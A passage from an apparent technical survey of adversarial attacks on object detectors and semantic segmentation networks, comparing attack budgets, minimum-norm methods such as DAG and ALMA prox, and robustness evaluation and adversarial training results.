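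Against a Faster R-CNN, five steps of the attack took 672 to 691 milliseconds, depending on the threshold, while five steps of the PGD baseline took 705. The saving is at most 5%, because the forward and backward passes still run through the whole backbone. With one step, the times were almost the same.

The gain in damage was larger. On PASCAL VOC, one step reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 0.778 to 0.204, and five steps reduced it to 0.056. Five steps of the PGD baseline reduced it only to 0.388. This baseline looks weak, because TOG is also a form of PGD and left a Faster R-CNN with an mAP below 3% after ten steps. The perturbations were also large. The image quality figures rule out the smaller of the two limits that Cilloni and colleagues used, so the limit was probably 0.1, or 25.5 gray levels. That is about three times TOG's limit.

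Like DAG's rule for choosing proposals, the method ignores candidates that have little chance of becoming detections, so that the huge number of irrelevant outputs does not dominate the gradient. But a fixed threshold can exclude too many candidates. Cilloni and colleagues had to lower it to 0.1 for SSD300, because a threshold of 0.5 often left no scores and therefore no gradient.

### Ten steps against detection transformers

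The same short budget now works on detection transformers. Yahn and colleagues use ten iterations for their attack on classes and boxes. They split the change to the image into two maps of the same size, a perturbation $P$ and a weight map $A$, and multiply them entry by entry:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi\big(x + A \circ P\big)$$

At the start, $A$ is 1 everywhere and $P$ is random noise. In each iteration, the attack updates $P$ with a sign step and $A$ with a step proportional to its gradient, so areas where a change does more damage get larger weights. The weight map tends to concentrate on the main objects first and then spread into the background. This gives a sign-step attack some of the unevenness that DAG gets by scaling its steps to the gradient. Yahn and colleagues report that the learned map improved the attack by up to 30.6% over versions without it.

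Jayasundara and colleagues also use ten steps, but they attack the encoder's attention. For each cell inside a detected object, their attack pushes the attention scores, which softmax turns into attention weights, toward a corrupted version of their clean values. In the simplest version, the target for every score is zero, which would make the cell draw equally on the whole picture instead of focusing on its own object.

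The next table compares their results with those of Yahn and colleagues and with older attacks transferred from other detectors. The scores are mAP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. DINO is a later detector based on DETR in which each cell uses only a few sampled positions.

| Attack | Limit, gray levels | Iterations | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 42.1 | 56.8 |
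| DAG, transferred | 16 | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA, transferred | 16 | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| RAP, transferred | 16 | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| Yahn and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Jayasundara and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 0.97 | 1.44 |

UEA has no advantage over DAG here, even though its feature loss was meant to help it transfer. The two short attacks do far better with a smaller perturbation limit and a fifth of the iterations, but they use the transformers' own gradients. The table therefore does not show how well DAG's loss would work if an attacker applied it directly to a transformer's predictions.

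The choice of loss clearly mattered on DETR, where Jayasundara and colleagues did better with five iterations than Yahn and colleagues with ten. Their lead on DINO depends partly on picking the right corruption for each detector. The 1.44% score comes from reversing the order of the attention scores. When they used equal attention scores on all models, DINO kept 4.73%, and a version with a ConvNeXt backbone kept 3.98%, slightly more than the 3.9% left by the older attack.

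Attacking all six encoder layers at once left DETR with 1.03%, no better for the attacker than the 0.97% left by attacking the last layer alone. The last layer feeds the part of the network that makes the detections, so attacking the earlier layers too adds little.

These attacks all spread a faint change over the image. Others, such as *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026), put a visible patch on the object. Their results are not comparable with those above because a patch does not have to be faint.

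### Predicting how many steps an image needs

A fixed budget of ten steps wastes computation on easy images and may be too short for hard ones. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) tried to estimate how hard an image is to attack before the attack starts. They studied only detection, using attacks that stop YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, from detecting people.

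Their estimate asks how far the image has to move before the detector misses a person. If $s$ is the detector's confidence in that person and $\tau$ the threshold for reporting a detection, the margin is $g = \ln s - \ln \tau$. One gradient gives the rate $b$ at which the margin falls along the steepest direction, and one further computation gives the curvature $\kappa$ along it. The estimated distance to a margin of zero is

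$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

With a confidence of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.25, the margin is 1.28. If $b$ is 2 and there is no curvature, the distance is 0.64. If $b$ is still 2 but $\kappa$ is 1, the margin falls more and more slowly, so the distance is 0.80. The score for the image is the smallest distance among its people, because Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful once any one person disappears.

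Xu and colleagues then ran PGD for up to 500 iterations and compared the score with the iteration at which the attack first succeeded. The rank correlation was 0.975 on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, and 0.92 on EventPed, a harder set of pedestrian images. For TOG on BDD100K, the correlation was only 0.61, and it fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three. They suggest that the number of iterations TOG needs depends on interactions among several people, which the smallest distance cannot capture.

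Giving harder images more iterations saved PGD 11.4 iterations per image on BDD100K at the same success rate. In the other three comparisons, it saved between 2.1 and 2.4 iterations. On EventPed, PGD's success rate was 0.4 percentage points higher with a uniform budget of similar size.

DAG would probably gain less from such a forecast because it already stops when it succeeds, so easy images use few iterations anyway. The score would also need a different definition. DAG has to fool every target, so the number of iterations it needs should depend on the hardest targets and on the conflicts between them. The falling correlation for TOG suggests that such conflicts are hard to predict from one target at a time.

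### Reusing computation between steps

An attack can also run faster if each iteration uses less computation, since consecutive iterations run nearly the same image through the same network. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured how much each layer's input changes from one PGD step to the next. In an undefended 18-layer classifier, the input to the 17th layer changed by 47% at first but by only 12% three steps later. The input to the first layer changed by about 1% throughout.

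Their attack, Spiking-PGD, compares this change with a threshold in every layer. If the change is larger, the layer runs as usual. Otherwise, the attack reuses the layer's previous output. A reused output has no link to the current image, so ordinary backpropagation would return a gradient of zero. Hou and colleagues therefore pass the gradient through the layer explicitly, as if it had just run.

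At equal computation, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than PGD on the small images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the difference was largest at low budgets. When Hou and colleagues used it for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network was almost as accurate and robust as with ordinary PGD, with less than 30% of the computation. They measure computation as the share of layer operations that the attack runs in full. The backward pass still goes through reused layers, so the saving in running time may be smaller.

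Hou and colleagues tested Spiking-PGD on image classifiers and on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but not on detection or segmentation. DAG's steps are much smaller than PGD's, so most layers' outputs should change little between iterations, and Hou and colleagues found that Spiking-PGD saved more computation when the perturbation limit was smaller. But DAG also uses the logits to decide which targets are active and when to stop. If an early layer's output is reused, the later layers don't receive the latest change to the image, so DAG could drop or keep the wrong targets, and it would need a full forward pass to confirm that it had finished.

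Memory is another obstacle for segmentation, because this attack has to keep the layers' outputs from one iteration to the next. On a full Cityscapes image, those outputs could make the attack too large to fit in GPU memory.

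## Spending more iterations to find smaller perturbations

The attacks in the last two sections do more damage per iteration or finish in less time than DAG. Rony and colleagues instead criticize DAG for stopping at the first perturbation that works, without shrinking it. Its perturbations therefore overstate how large a change the network can withstand.

### The smallest perturbation that works

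Rony and colleagues look for the perturbation $\delta$ with the smallest ℓ∞ norm that makes the network mislabel every pixel:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta,t_i)\neq y_i \ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,d$$

Every value in the perturbed image must also lie between 0 and 1. Each of the $d$ pixels adds one constraint, so a Cityscapes image has over two million.

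*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how much damage an attacker can do within a given perturbation limit from how large a perturbation the attacker needs to do a given amount of damage. PGD and its reweighted versions address the first question, and Rony and colleagues address the second.

No attack can show that the perturbation it finds is the smallest possible. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the size of that perturbation is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

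### Why one penalty weight is not enough

Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers minimizes the perturbation's size plus a constant times a loss. A binary search finds the constant, raising it when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds. This works because there is one constant and one yes-or-no result. In segmentation, there can be two million constants, one for each pixel, and the attacker can't tell from a failed attack which ones to raise.

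A single constant for all pixels would avoid the search, but the pixels may need different weights. In the first toy problem, with margins $1.2-2a+b$ and $0.6+a-2b$, the smallest successful change lies just beyond $(a,b)=(1,\,0.8)$. Its norm depends only on $a$, so the two targets' combined push at that point must be on $a$ alone. Their downhill directions are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 combine these into (1, 0). Equal weights, as in DAG, would also push $b$ upward, and the norm would not counteract that push.

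Other classifier attacks adjust the perturbation limit instead of a penalty weight. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced one called FMN, which tightens or loosens the limit as it takes projected gradient steps. Rony and colleagues adapted it to segmentation by averaging the loss over the pixels, which again gives every pixel the same weight.

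### ALMA prox: a weight for every pixel

Rony and colleagues call their own attack ALMA prox. It extends ALMA, an earlier attack on classifiers that uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to minimize a function under constraints. For each pixel, it measures how far the network is from making an error:

$$d_i = \frac{z_y - \max_{c\neq y} z_c}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The cat pixel with logits 5, 3 and 1 has $d_i$ = 2/4 = 0.5. Once the network mislabels a pixel, $d_i$ is negative.

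Each pixel then adds a penalty to the loss, with its own multiplier $\mu_i$ and growth parameter $\rho_i$:

$$P(d_i) = \begin{cases} \mu_i d_i + \mu_i\rho_i d_i^2 + \tfrac16\rho_i^2 d_i^3 & \text{if } d_i \ge 0\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu_i d_i}{1-\max(1,\rho_i)\,d_i} & \text{if } d_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve is the pixel's weight in the gradient, and the multiplier moves toward that slope after each iteration. ALMA prox starts with $\mu_i$ = 1 and $\rho_i$ = 0.01. The slope is then 1.01 at $d_i$ = 0.5 and 0.44 at $d_i$ = −0.5, so the multiplier grows while the network labels the pixel correctly and shrinks once the network mislabels it. If a pixel makes too little progress toward being mislabeled, $\rho_i$ doubles. After ten doublings, the slope at $d_i$ = 0.5 would be about 24, even with the multiplier still at 1.

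The weight also changes smoothly at the decision boundary. A pixel at $d_i$ = −0.01 keeps 98% of its starting weight, whereas DAG drops a pixel as soon as it is misclassified. Fewer pixels should therefore return to the correct class.

Two further rules deal with the huge number of constraints. The first masks out the pixels that are hardest to attack, because their multipliers would otherwise keep growing and enlarge the perturbation. The masked share rises steadily from zero at the first iteration to 1% at the last. When Rony and colleagues tested the mask on one network, it made the perturbations only slightly smaller.

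The second rule multiplies every $d_i$ by a common factor, which starts at 1 and never drops below 0.1. Whenever at least 99% of the pixels are misclassified, the factor falls by about 2%, so the penalties weaken relative to the norm and the perturbation can shrink. Otherwise, the factor rises by about 2%. The attack therefore keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success, where DAG would stop.

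### Shrinking the largest changes together

Ordinary gradient descent is poor at reducing an ℓ∞ norm because the norm depends only on the largest change. For example, if a perturbation has the values 4, 3 and −1, the gradient of its norm is (1, 0, 0). A step of size 3 gives (1, 3, −1), which reduces the norm only from 4 to 3.

ALMA prox instead alternates between two moves. A gradient step first lowers the penalties and ignores the norm. A proximal step then replaces the result $\delta$ with the nearby perturbation $p$ that best balances closeness to $\delta$ against a small norm:

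$$\operatorname{prox}(\delta) = \arg\min_{p}\ \tfrac12\lVert p-\delta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert p\rVert_\infty$$

The minimum is over only those perturbations that leave a valid image. In effect, the step reduces every change larger in magnitude than some cap to the cap and leaves the others alone. If no value is at the edge of the valid range, the cap is set so that the reductions add up to $\lambda$. For the three values above and $\lambda$ = 3, the cap is 2, since cutting 4 and 3 to 2 removes 3 in total. The result is (2, 2, −1), with a norm of 2.

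The actual attack weights the squared distance by the recent size of each value's gradient, which changes the cap but not the clipping. It finds the cap with a search of at most 29 steps, which adds little time because the search doesn't run the network.

### Counting mislabelled pixels

Comparing attacks by the norm of their perturbations is fair only if the attacks do the same damage. Rony and colleagues measure damage by the attack pixel success rate, the share of an image's labelled pixels that the network misclassifies. They count an attack as successful at 99%, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. They reject mIoU because it gives small regions too much weight and does not show how many of the constraints an attack has met.

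*Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses the same measure. In that study, networks scored up to 6.84% without any attack, because the measure also counts errors on clean images.

### DAG against ALMA prox

On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+ and a ResNet-50 backbone, DAG needed a norm of 8/255 to fool about 75% of the images. ALMA prox fooled all of them with norms below 0.55/255. The next table gives the norms on this network in gray levels (units of 1/255), with a failed attack counted as 255. Untargeted attacks aimed for any wrong label, and targeted attacks aimed for the chosen street scene.

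| Attack | Untargeted, median | Untargeted, mean | Targeted, median | Targeted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 255 | 236.77 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| PGD, logit difference | 17.75 | 24.23 | 8.37 | 67.86 |
| FMN | 1.97 | 96.57 | 255 | 254.36 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 2.82 | 14.51 | 14.41 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 6.30 | 7.51 | 11.34 | 12.96 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

DAG's median perturbation norm was 26 times that of ALMA prox for the untargeted goal and 10 times for the targeted one. ALMA prox ran about eight times as many iterations as DAG. But giving DAG more iterations does not close the gap, because a smaller step hardly reduces its norm.

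But DAG was reliable, with a mean perturbation size close to its median for both goals, while several of the adapted classifier attacks failed on many images. For the untargeted goal, PGD with cross-entropy failed on more than half of the images and FMN failed on about 35%. For the targeted goal, FMN failed on nearly every image. PDPGD, which also uses a proximal step, found smaller untargeted perturbations than DAG but larger targeted ones.

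PGD's results fit the earlier analysis of cross-entropy. In an untargeted attack, pixels that are already mislabelled dominate the gradient, which hurts most when only the last few percent of pixels still need to change. In a targeted attack, PGD lowers the cross-entropy of the chosen label, and a pixel's gradient fades as the network becomes confident in that label. The pixels that still need to change then dominate, and cross-entropy did better than the logit difference in targeted attacks.

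DAG also worked against a DeepLabV3 hardened by adversarial training. On Cityscapes, FMN and PDPGD failed on every image in the targeted attack, while the median perturbation size was 31.60 for DAG and 3.64 for ALMA prox. In the untargeted attack, the medians were 16.99 for DAG and 0.81 for ALMA prox.

### What the ℓ∞ norm leaves out

The comparison measures the same quantity that ALMA prox minimizes. This counts against DAG, whose proportional steps concentrate the change in a few values.

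The 2017 results suggest that the gap in typical change may be much smaller. Xie and colleagues' perceptibility values for segmentation correspond to a root-mean-square change of 0.37 to 0.44 gray levels. On PASCAL VOC, ALMA prox had median ℓ∞ norms of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.51 gray levels on three undefended networks, and the root-mean-square change can't exceed the ℓ∞ norm. The comparison is loose because DAG was tested on older networks and did not attack their background pixels. Rony and colleagues report only ℓ∞ norms, so we can't tell from their results how close the two attacks are in root-mean-square change.

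Perturbations with a norm below half a gray level also have no direct practical use, because saving the image as an 8-bit file would remove them completely. ALMA prox's results on undefended networks are best read as measurements of how close each image is to making the network fail.

### Where ALMA prox overestimates

ALMA prox can also make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues compared it with Auto-PGD using their masked loss on 160 PASCAL VOC images. The two attacks did about equally well on an undefended UPerNet. On an adversarially trained version, with a limit of 32/255, ALMA prox failed to reach the 99% threshold on 77% of the images, while Auto-PGD reached it on all of them in 300 iterations. But each Auto-PGD run covers only one limit, so finding the smallest successful perturbation would take several runs.

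Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested ten attacks on Cityscapes with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. DAG and ALMA prox do not enforce such a limit, so the study reduced their finished perturbations to fit it. The table gives the mIoU in percent, computed for each image and then averaged, for three DeepLabV3 networks. The last column uses the most damaging of the ten attacks for each image.

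| Training images | No attack | DAG, step 0.003 | ALMA prox | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 51.18 | 1.04 | 1.87 | 0.00 |
| Half perturbed (DDC-AT) | 49.63 | 20.80 | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| All perturbed (PGD) | 33.37 | 33.51 | 30.86 | 15.86 |

DAG did slightly more damage than ALMA prox on the undefended network but had no effect on the most robust one. Cutting the perturbations to a limit of 8 gray levels probably explains much of this, because an attack that needs 17 has its largest changes reduced by more than half. Before the cut, ALMA prox was clearly the best of the minimizing attacks wherever small perturbations were enough, while the others helped on images that needed large ones.

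DAG can even succeed where ALMA prox fails. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked PSPNets for Cityscapes. DAG was the most successful of three minimum-perturbation attacks on the two networks trained on half clean and half perturbed images, although the paper calls it "rather weak". For a significant share of the images, ALMA prox could not make these networks misclassify 99% of the pixels. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that this training makes the gradients misleading in a way that hinders ALMA prox more than DAG.

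They therefore recommend running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Scionis and colleagues have since developed a procedure that does this for image classifiers. It divides a fixed number of network passes among several minimum-norm attacks, repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improves the combined result most per pass. Some attacks needed only 100 to 200 passes, because more passes rarely shrank their perturbations.

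### Detectors and lower bounds

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) similarly looks for the smallest change to the image that makes a detector misdetect objects. Its constraints apply to the class confidence of the boxes left after non-maximum suppression, so it has far fewer constraints than a segmentation attack.

Massena and colleagues compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. They train segmentation networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, so a change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ in the image can move the logits by at most $L\epsilon$. A pixel whose top two logits differ by $m$ keeps its label unless the image changes by at least $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

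The minimum changes for several pixels combine as the square root of their summed squares. If each of 100 pixels needs a change of at least 0.01, fooling all of them needs a change of at least 0.1. Combining the smallest of these minimums gives a guaranteed minimum for any chosen share of errors, in under 0.1 seconds for a 1024×1024 image. The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can produce any combination of logit changes within the bound. It also applies only to networks built this way and to Euclidean length, so it cannot be used to measure how close ALMA prox's ℓ∞ norms on ordinary networks come to the true minimum.

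## Short attacks in robustness tests and adversarial training

Nobody can compute the smallest successful perturbation for an ordinary segmentation network, so researchers judge a defense by the attacks it withstands. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable, but an attack may fail either because the network is robust or because the attack stopped too soon. The number of iterations also matters in adversarial training, which runs an attack on every batch of training images to make the network robust.

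### Ten steps against a hundred

Gu and colleagues showed in 2022 how much a short test can overstate a defense's robustness. They attacked several versions of a PSPNet using PGD with a limit of 8/255 and recorded the mIoU after 10, 20 and 100 steps. The versions differed in the attack used for adversarial training and in its number of steps. One used DDC-AT, a 2021 defense that adds extra branches to the network during training and uses three attack steps.

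| Attack used in training | Cityscapes, 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | VOC, 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 5.21 | 4.09 | 3.37 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 28.79 | 17.30 | 3.95 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 13.89 |
| DDC-AT, 3 steps | 24.40 | 20.90 | 12.97 | 28.46 | 19.03 | 10.51 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 33.52 | 25.23 | 13.04 | 26.60 | 20.69 | 14.49 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 26.00 | 24.75 | 22.80 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 16.97 |
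| SegPGD, 7 steps | 27.13 | 25.56 | 23.13 | 25.73 | 22.05 | 19.23 |

The short test also ranks the defenses in the wrong order. On Cityscapes, the model trained with three-step PGD scores higher than the one trained with seven-step PGD after 10 attack steps (28.79% against 26.00%), but much lower after 100 (3.95% against 22.80%). On VOC, DDC-AT has the highest score of the five defenses after 10 attack steps and the lowest after 100.

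In these attacks, each step was a third of the perturbation limit, so three steps could change a pixel value by the full amount allowed. The later steps mostly changed which values went up and which went down.

Short tests remain common. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 detectors, uses 20 steps throughout, citing earlier work that found 20 enough, especially for comparing networks. That is reasonable for undefended networks, since the undefended PSPNet was already down to 0.61% on Cityscapes after 20 steps. At a limit of 8/255, almost every segmentation network in the benchmark failed completely, which left nothing to compare. For hardened networks, however, 20 steps can give the wrong ranking. In the table above, three-step SegPGD training is slightly ahead of seven-step PGD training after 20 steps on Cityscapes, but almost ten points behind after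 100.

### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Running one attack for more iterations is not always enough, because each loss misses some adversarial perturbations that another would find. Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) therefore runs three attacks for 300 iterations each, using the Jensen–Shannon loss, the masked cross-entropy and the class-balanced masked cross-entropy. The perturbation limit tightens during each run. For each image, SEA keeps the result with the lowest pixel accuracy.

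Choosing the worst result for mIoU is harder, because mIoU pools the pixels of the whole test set and swapping one image's result changes the totals for several classes. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack's result whenever that lowers the mIoU. The mIoU usually stops falling after 5 to 10 rounds, and the search takes almost no time because it only recombines pixel counts.

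Models were much less robust under SEA than under earlier attacks. SEA left up to 17.2 points less pixel accuracy and 10.3 points less mIoU than 300 iterations of SegPGD, and up to 28.5 and 20.9 points less than CosPGD. The 17.2-point gap comes from an adversarially trained UPerNet for PASCAL VOC at a perturbation limit of 12/255, where pixel accuracy was 45.3% under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA.

Combining attacks explains only part of that gap, since SEA also uses 900 iterations in total and a better optimizer than SegPGD's. When Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss the same optimizer, the best single attack, TsallisPGD, left this network at 30.7%. SEA's 28.1% is still lower because different losses succeed on different images.

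SEA, the stronger test, reduced the accuracy of the DDC-AT network on VOC to 0.2% at 2/255, a quarter of the limit used in its training. At 8/255 both accuracy and mIoU were zero, so even the 10.51% that Gu and colleagues measured after 100 steps overstated the network's robustness.

Croce and colleagues found that running 500 iterations per loss improved the results too little to justify the computation. They also warn that SEA relies entirely on gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network with misleading gradients, although adversarial training does not normally produce such networks.

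### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks, including DAG, ALMA prox and the four losses of an earlier version of SEA, on 22 hardened networks. No network trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy. These included SegPGD-trained networks, which they retrained with the published code because the original weights were not available. The 13.04% and 23.13% in the table above are therefore probably overestimates too.

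DAG alone would have made the DDC-AT network for Cityscapes look much more robust. With a step of 0.001, DAG left it at 45.29% mIoU, while the ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02%. A likely reason is the cap of 200 iterations. The timings by Rony and colleagues imply that DAG needs roughly 320 iterations with this step on another hardened Cityscapes network, so the cap may have ended many runs too early.

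Training only on perturbed images gave some real robustness but greatly reduced performance on clean images. A PSPNet trained this way with SegPGD kept 20.29% mIoU on Cityscapes under all ten attacks, but it reached only 31.19% on clean images, compared with 66.28% for ordinary training.

The networks that Croce and colleagues trained did much better on both counts, but Halmosi and colleagues found a weakness that doesn't show up in the usual score. The standard mIoU pools each class's pixels over all images before computing the IoU. Suppose one photograph contains a 50,000-pixel bird and another a 1,000-pixel bird. If an attack erases the small bird and leaves the large one intact, the pooled IoU for "bird" is 50,000/51,000, or 98%. Averaging the IoUs of the two images gives 50%.

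For the smaller of the two UPerNets that Halmosi and colleagues tested, the pooled mIoU under attack was 32.79%, while the image-wise average was 13.20%. On clean images the two scores were close, at 72.09% and 74.07%. They conclude that the network learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. The predicted label maps support this, since the attacks deleted small birds completely and left a large one mostly in place.

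Background pixels can also make a network look more robust than it is. They make up 74% of the VOC validation set, so a network can keep a high pixel accuracy by classifying only the background correctly. The PSPNet trained only on SegPGD-perturbed VOC images kept 46.15% accuracy under attack, but 9.06% on object pixels.

The new attacks made little difference to the UPerNets. SEA had reduced the larger one's pixel accuracy to 71.0%, and the ten attacks together reduced it to 70.57%. The less favorable assessment comes mostly from the choice of metric.

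### Why training uses so few steps

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per image. An attack with $k$ steps adds $k$ more of each, so adversarial training on every image takes $k+1$ times as much computation. Three steps take four times as much and seven steps take eight times as much, while DAG's average of 30 to 55 iterations would take 31 to 56 times as much.

SegPGD training aims to make better use of a small number of attack steps. Gu and colleagues split each batch in half, perturb one half with SegPGD and minimize the sum of the losses on the two halves. With three attack steps in training, this raised the Cityscapes score after a 100-step attack from 3.95% to 13.04%, compared with PGD training that used the same computation. With seven steps, the score rose only from 22.80% to 23.13%. Increasing PGD training from three steps to seven helped more than switching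 to SegPGD's loss.

Croce and colleagues tried their own attack losses in adversarial training with up to five attack steps and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They consider this unsurprising, because the properties that make the Jensen–Shannon loss good for attacking a network are harmful when training one.

Single-step attacks require the least computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that the fast gradient sign method with a random start can train a robust classifier if the settings are tuned carefully. However, this training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply. Later work such as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports eliminating this problem.

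Gu and colleagues reported that one-step training does not work well for segmentation, because a single step produces perturbations too weak to fool the network. Their attack results fit this, since the mIoU of an undefended PSPNet for PASCAL VOC was about seven times as high after one step of the fast gradient sign method as after ten steps of PGD. Training on the weaker images exposes the network to few of the errors it needs to learn to avoid.

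Even two steps can be too few. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet on VOC for 50 epochs with two-step PGD, and the model kept 2.6% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. The same number of steps and epochs is enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Segmentation networks normally start from a backbone trained to classify clean ImageNet images. Croce and colleagues instead started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained the whole segmentation network. They call this PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training.

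The table compares the two starting points for the UPerNet on PASCAL VOC. The scores are pixel accuracy under SEA, in percent. The cost column is calculated with the $k+1$ rule, taking 50 epochs of ordinary training as 1.

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 50 | 3 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
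| Clean | 2 | 300 | 18 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Clean | 5 | 50 | 6 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Clean | 5 | 300 | 36 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

Training for 50 epochs from a robust backbone was about as good as training for 300 from a clean one. On ADE20K, 32 epochs from a robust backbone gave more robustness than 128 from a clean one. These counts exclude the training of the robust ImageNet classifier, but many such classifiers are publicly available.

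The third row also shows that two-step training can succeed without a robust backbone if it runs for long enough, so there is no fixed number of attack steps below which segmentation training fails.

### The Erosion Attack

In January 2026, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, proposed another attack for use in training. It targets correctly labelled pixels whose highest class probability is below a threshold $\tau_t$, which rises with the iteration $t$:

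$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The threshold starts at 0.8 and rises to 0.91 after one iteration, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three. The attack therefore flips uncertain pixels first, then more confident ones. The idea is that a network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so wrong labels nearby should make a confident pixel easier to flip. Object pixels get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. TsallisPGD works in the opposite order, from confident pixels to uncertain ones.

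With three training steps, a DeepLabV3 for Cityscapes kept 20.99% mIoU under 20 steps of PGD after erosion training, compared with 19.19% after PGD training. With seven steps, the figures were 25.41% and 21.92%. Erosion training scored higher in every such comparison, usually by one to four points.

It is unclear how much of this robustness is real, because the longest PGD test had only 20 steps. The three-step network's score fell from 30.54% at 10 steps to 20.99% at 20, which suggests that more steps would lower it further. The training also combines losses on clean and perturbed images, much like the mixture that left no robustness in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues.

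### Robust segmentation networks in 2026

The newest long-attack results come from Matyasko and colleagues, who ran TsallisPGD for 300 iterations on networks that Croce and colleagues had trained with PIR-AT. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in percent.

| Network | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |
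| UPerNet, ADE20K | 70.5 / 31.8 | 55.8 / 18.9 | 27.5 / 7.1 | 3.4 / 0.8 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 69.1 / 28.6 | 55.4 / 16.5 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 9.1 / 2.0 |

These networks were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and at that limit the choice of attack barely changes the measured accuracy. On the VOC network, plain cross-entropy PGD left 89.0% accuracy, almost the same as TsallisPGD. At 12/255, cross-entropy PGD left 53.1%, so testing with a weak attack overestimates robustness most when the perturbations are larger than those used in training.

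At 8/255, SEA (2024) reduces the VOC network to 34.6% mIoU, still lower than the 39.0% from TsallisPGD. One of SEA's losses targets mIoU directly, and SEA also chooses among three results for each image.

DDC-AT does have some robustness at much smaller perturbation limits. At 0.5/255, its VOC network kept 28.1% accuracy under TsallisPGD, while an undefended PSPNet kept 4.3%. At 1/255, the DDC-AT network kept only 2.3%.

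### Detectors

Tests of detector defenses have had the same problem. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, point out that earlier studies used attacks whose step size equalled the perturbation limit. They repeated the tests on PASCAL VOC with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the 8/255 limit. One defense, AARD, had a reported mAP of 41.5% at an IoU of 0.5 under an attack on the class loss. With the smaller steps, its mAP was 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% of an undefended SSD.

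AARD relies on a discriminator that separates clean images from perturbed ones. Li and colleagues found that it worked only against large perturbations and that several small updates could bypass it. Step size mattered here because a test that uses the full perturbation limit as its step size doesn't include the small changes that bypass the defense.

A robust backbone helps detectors as well. A Faster R-CNN adversarially trained from a clean backbone reached 19.0% under the class-loss attack, and a robust backbone combined with adjusted training settings raised this to 32.2%. The training method, FreeAT, saves computation by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it repeats each batch four times. Li and colleagues report robustness comparable to full PGD training, which takes 20 times as long.

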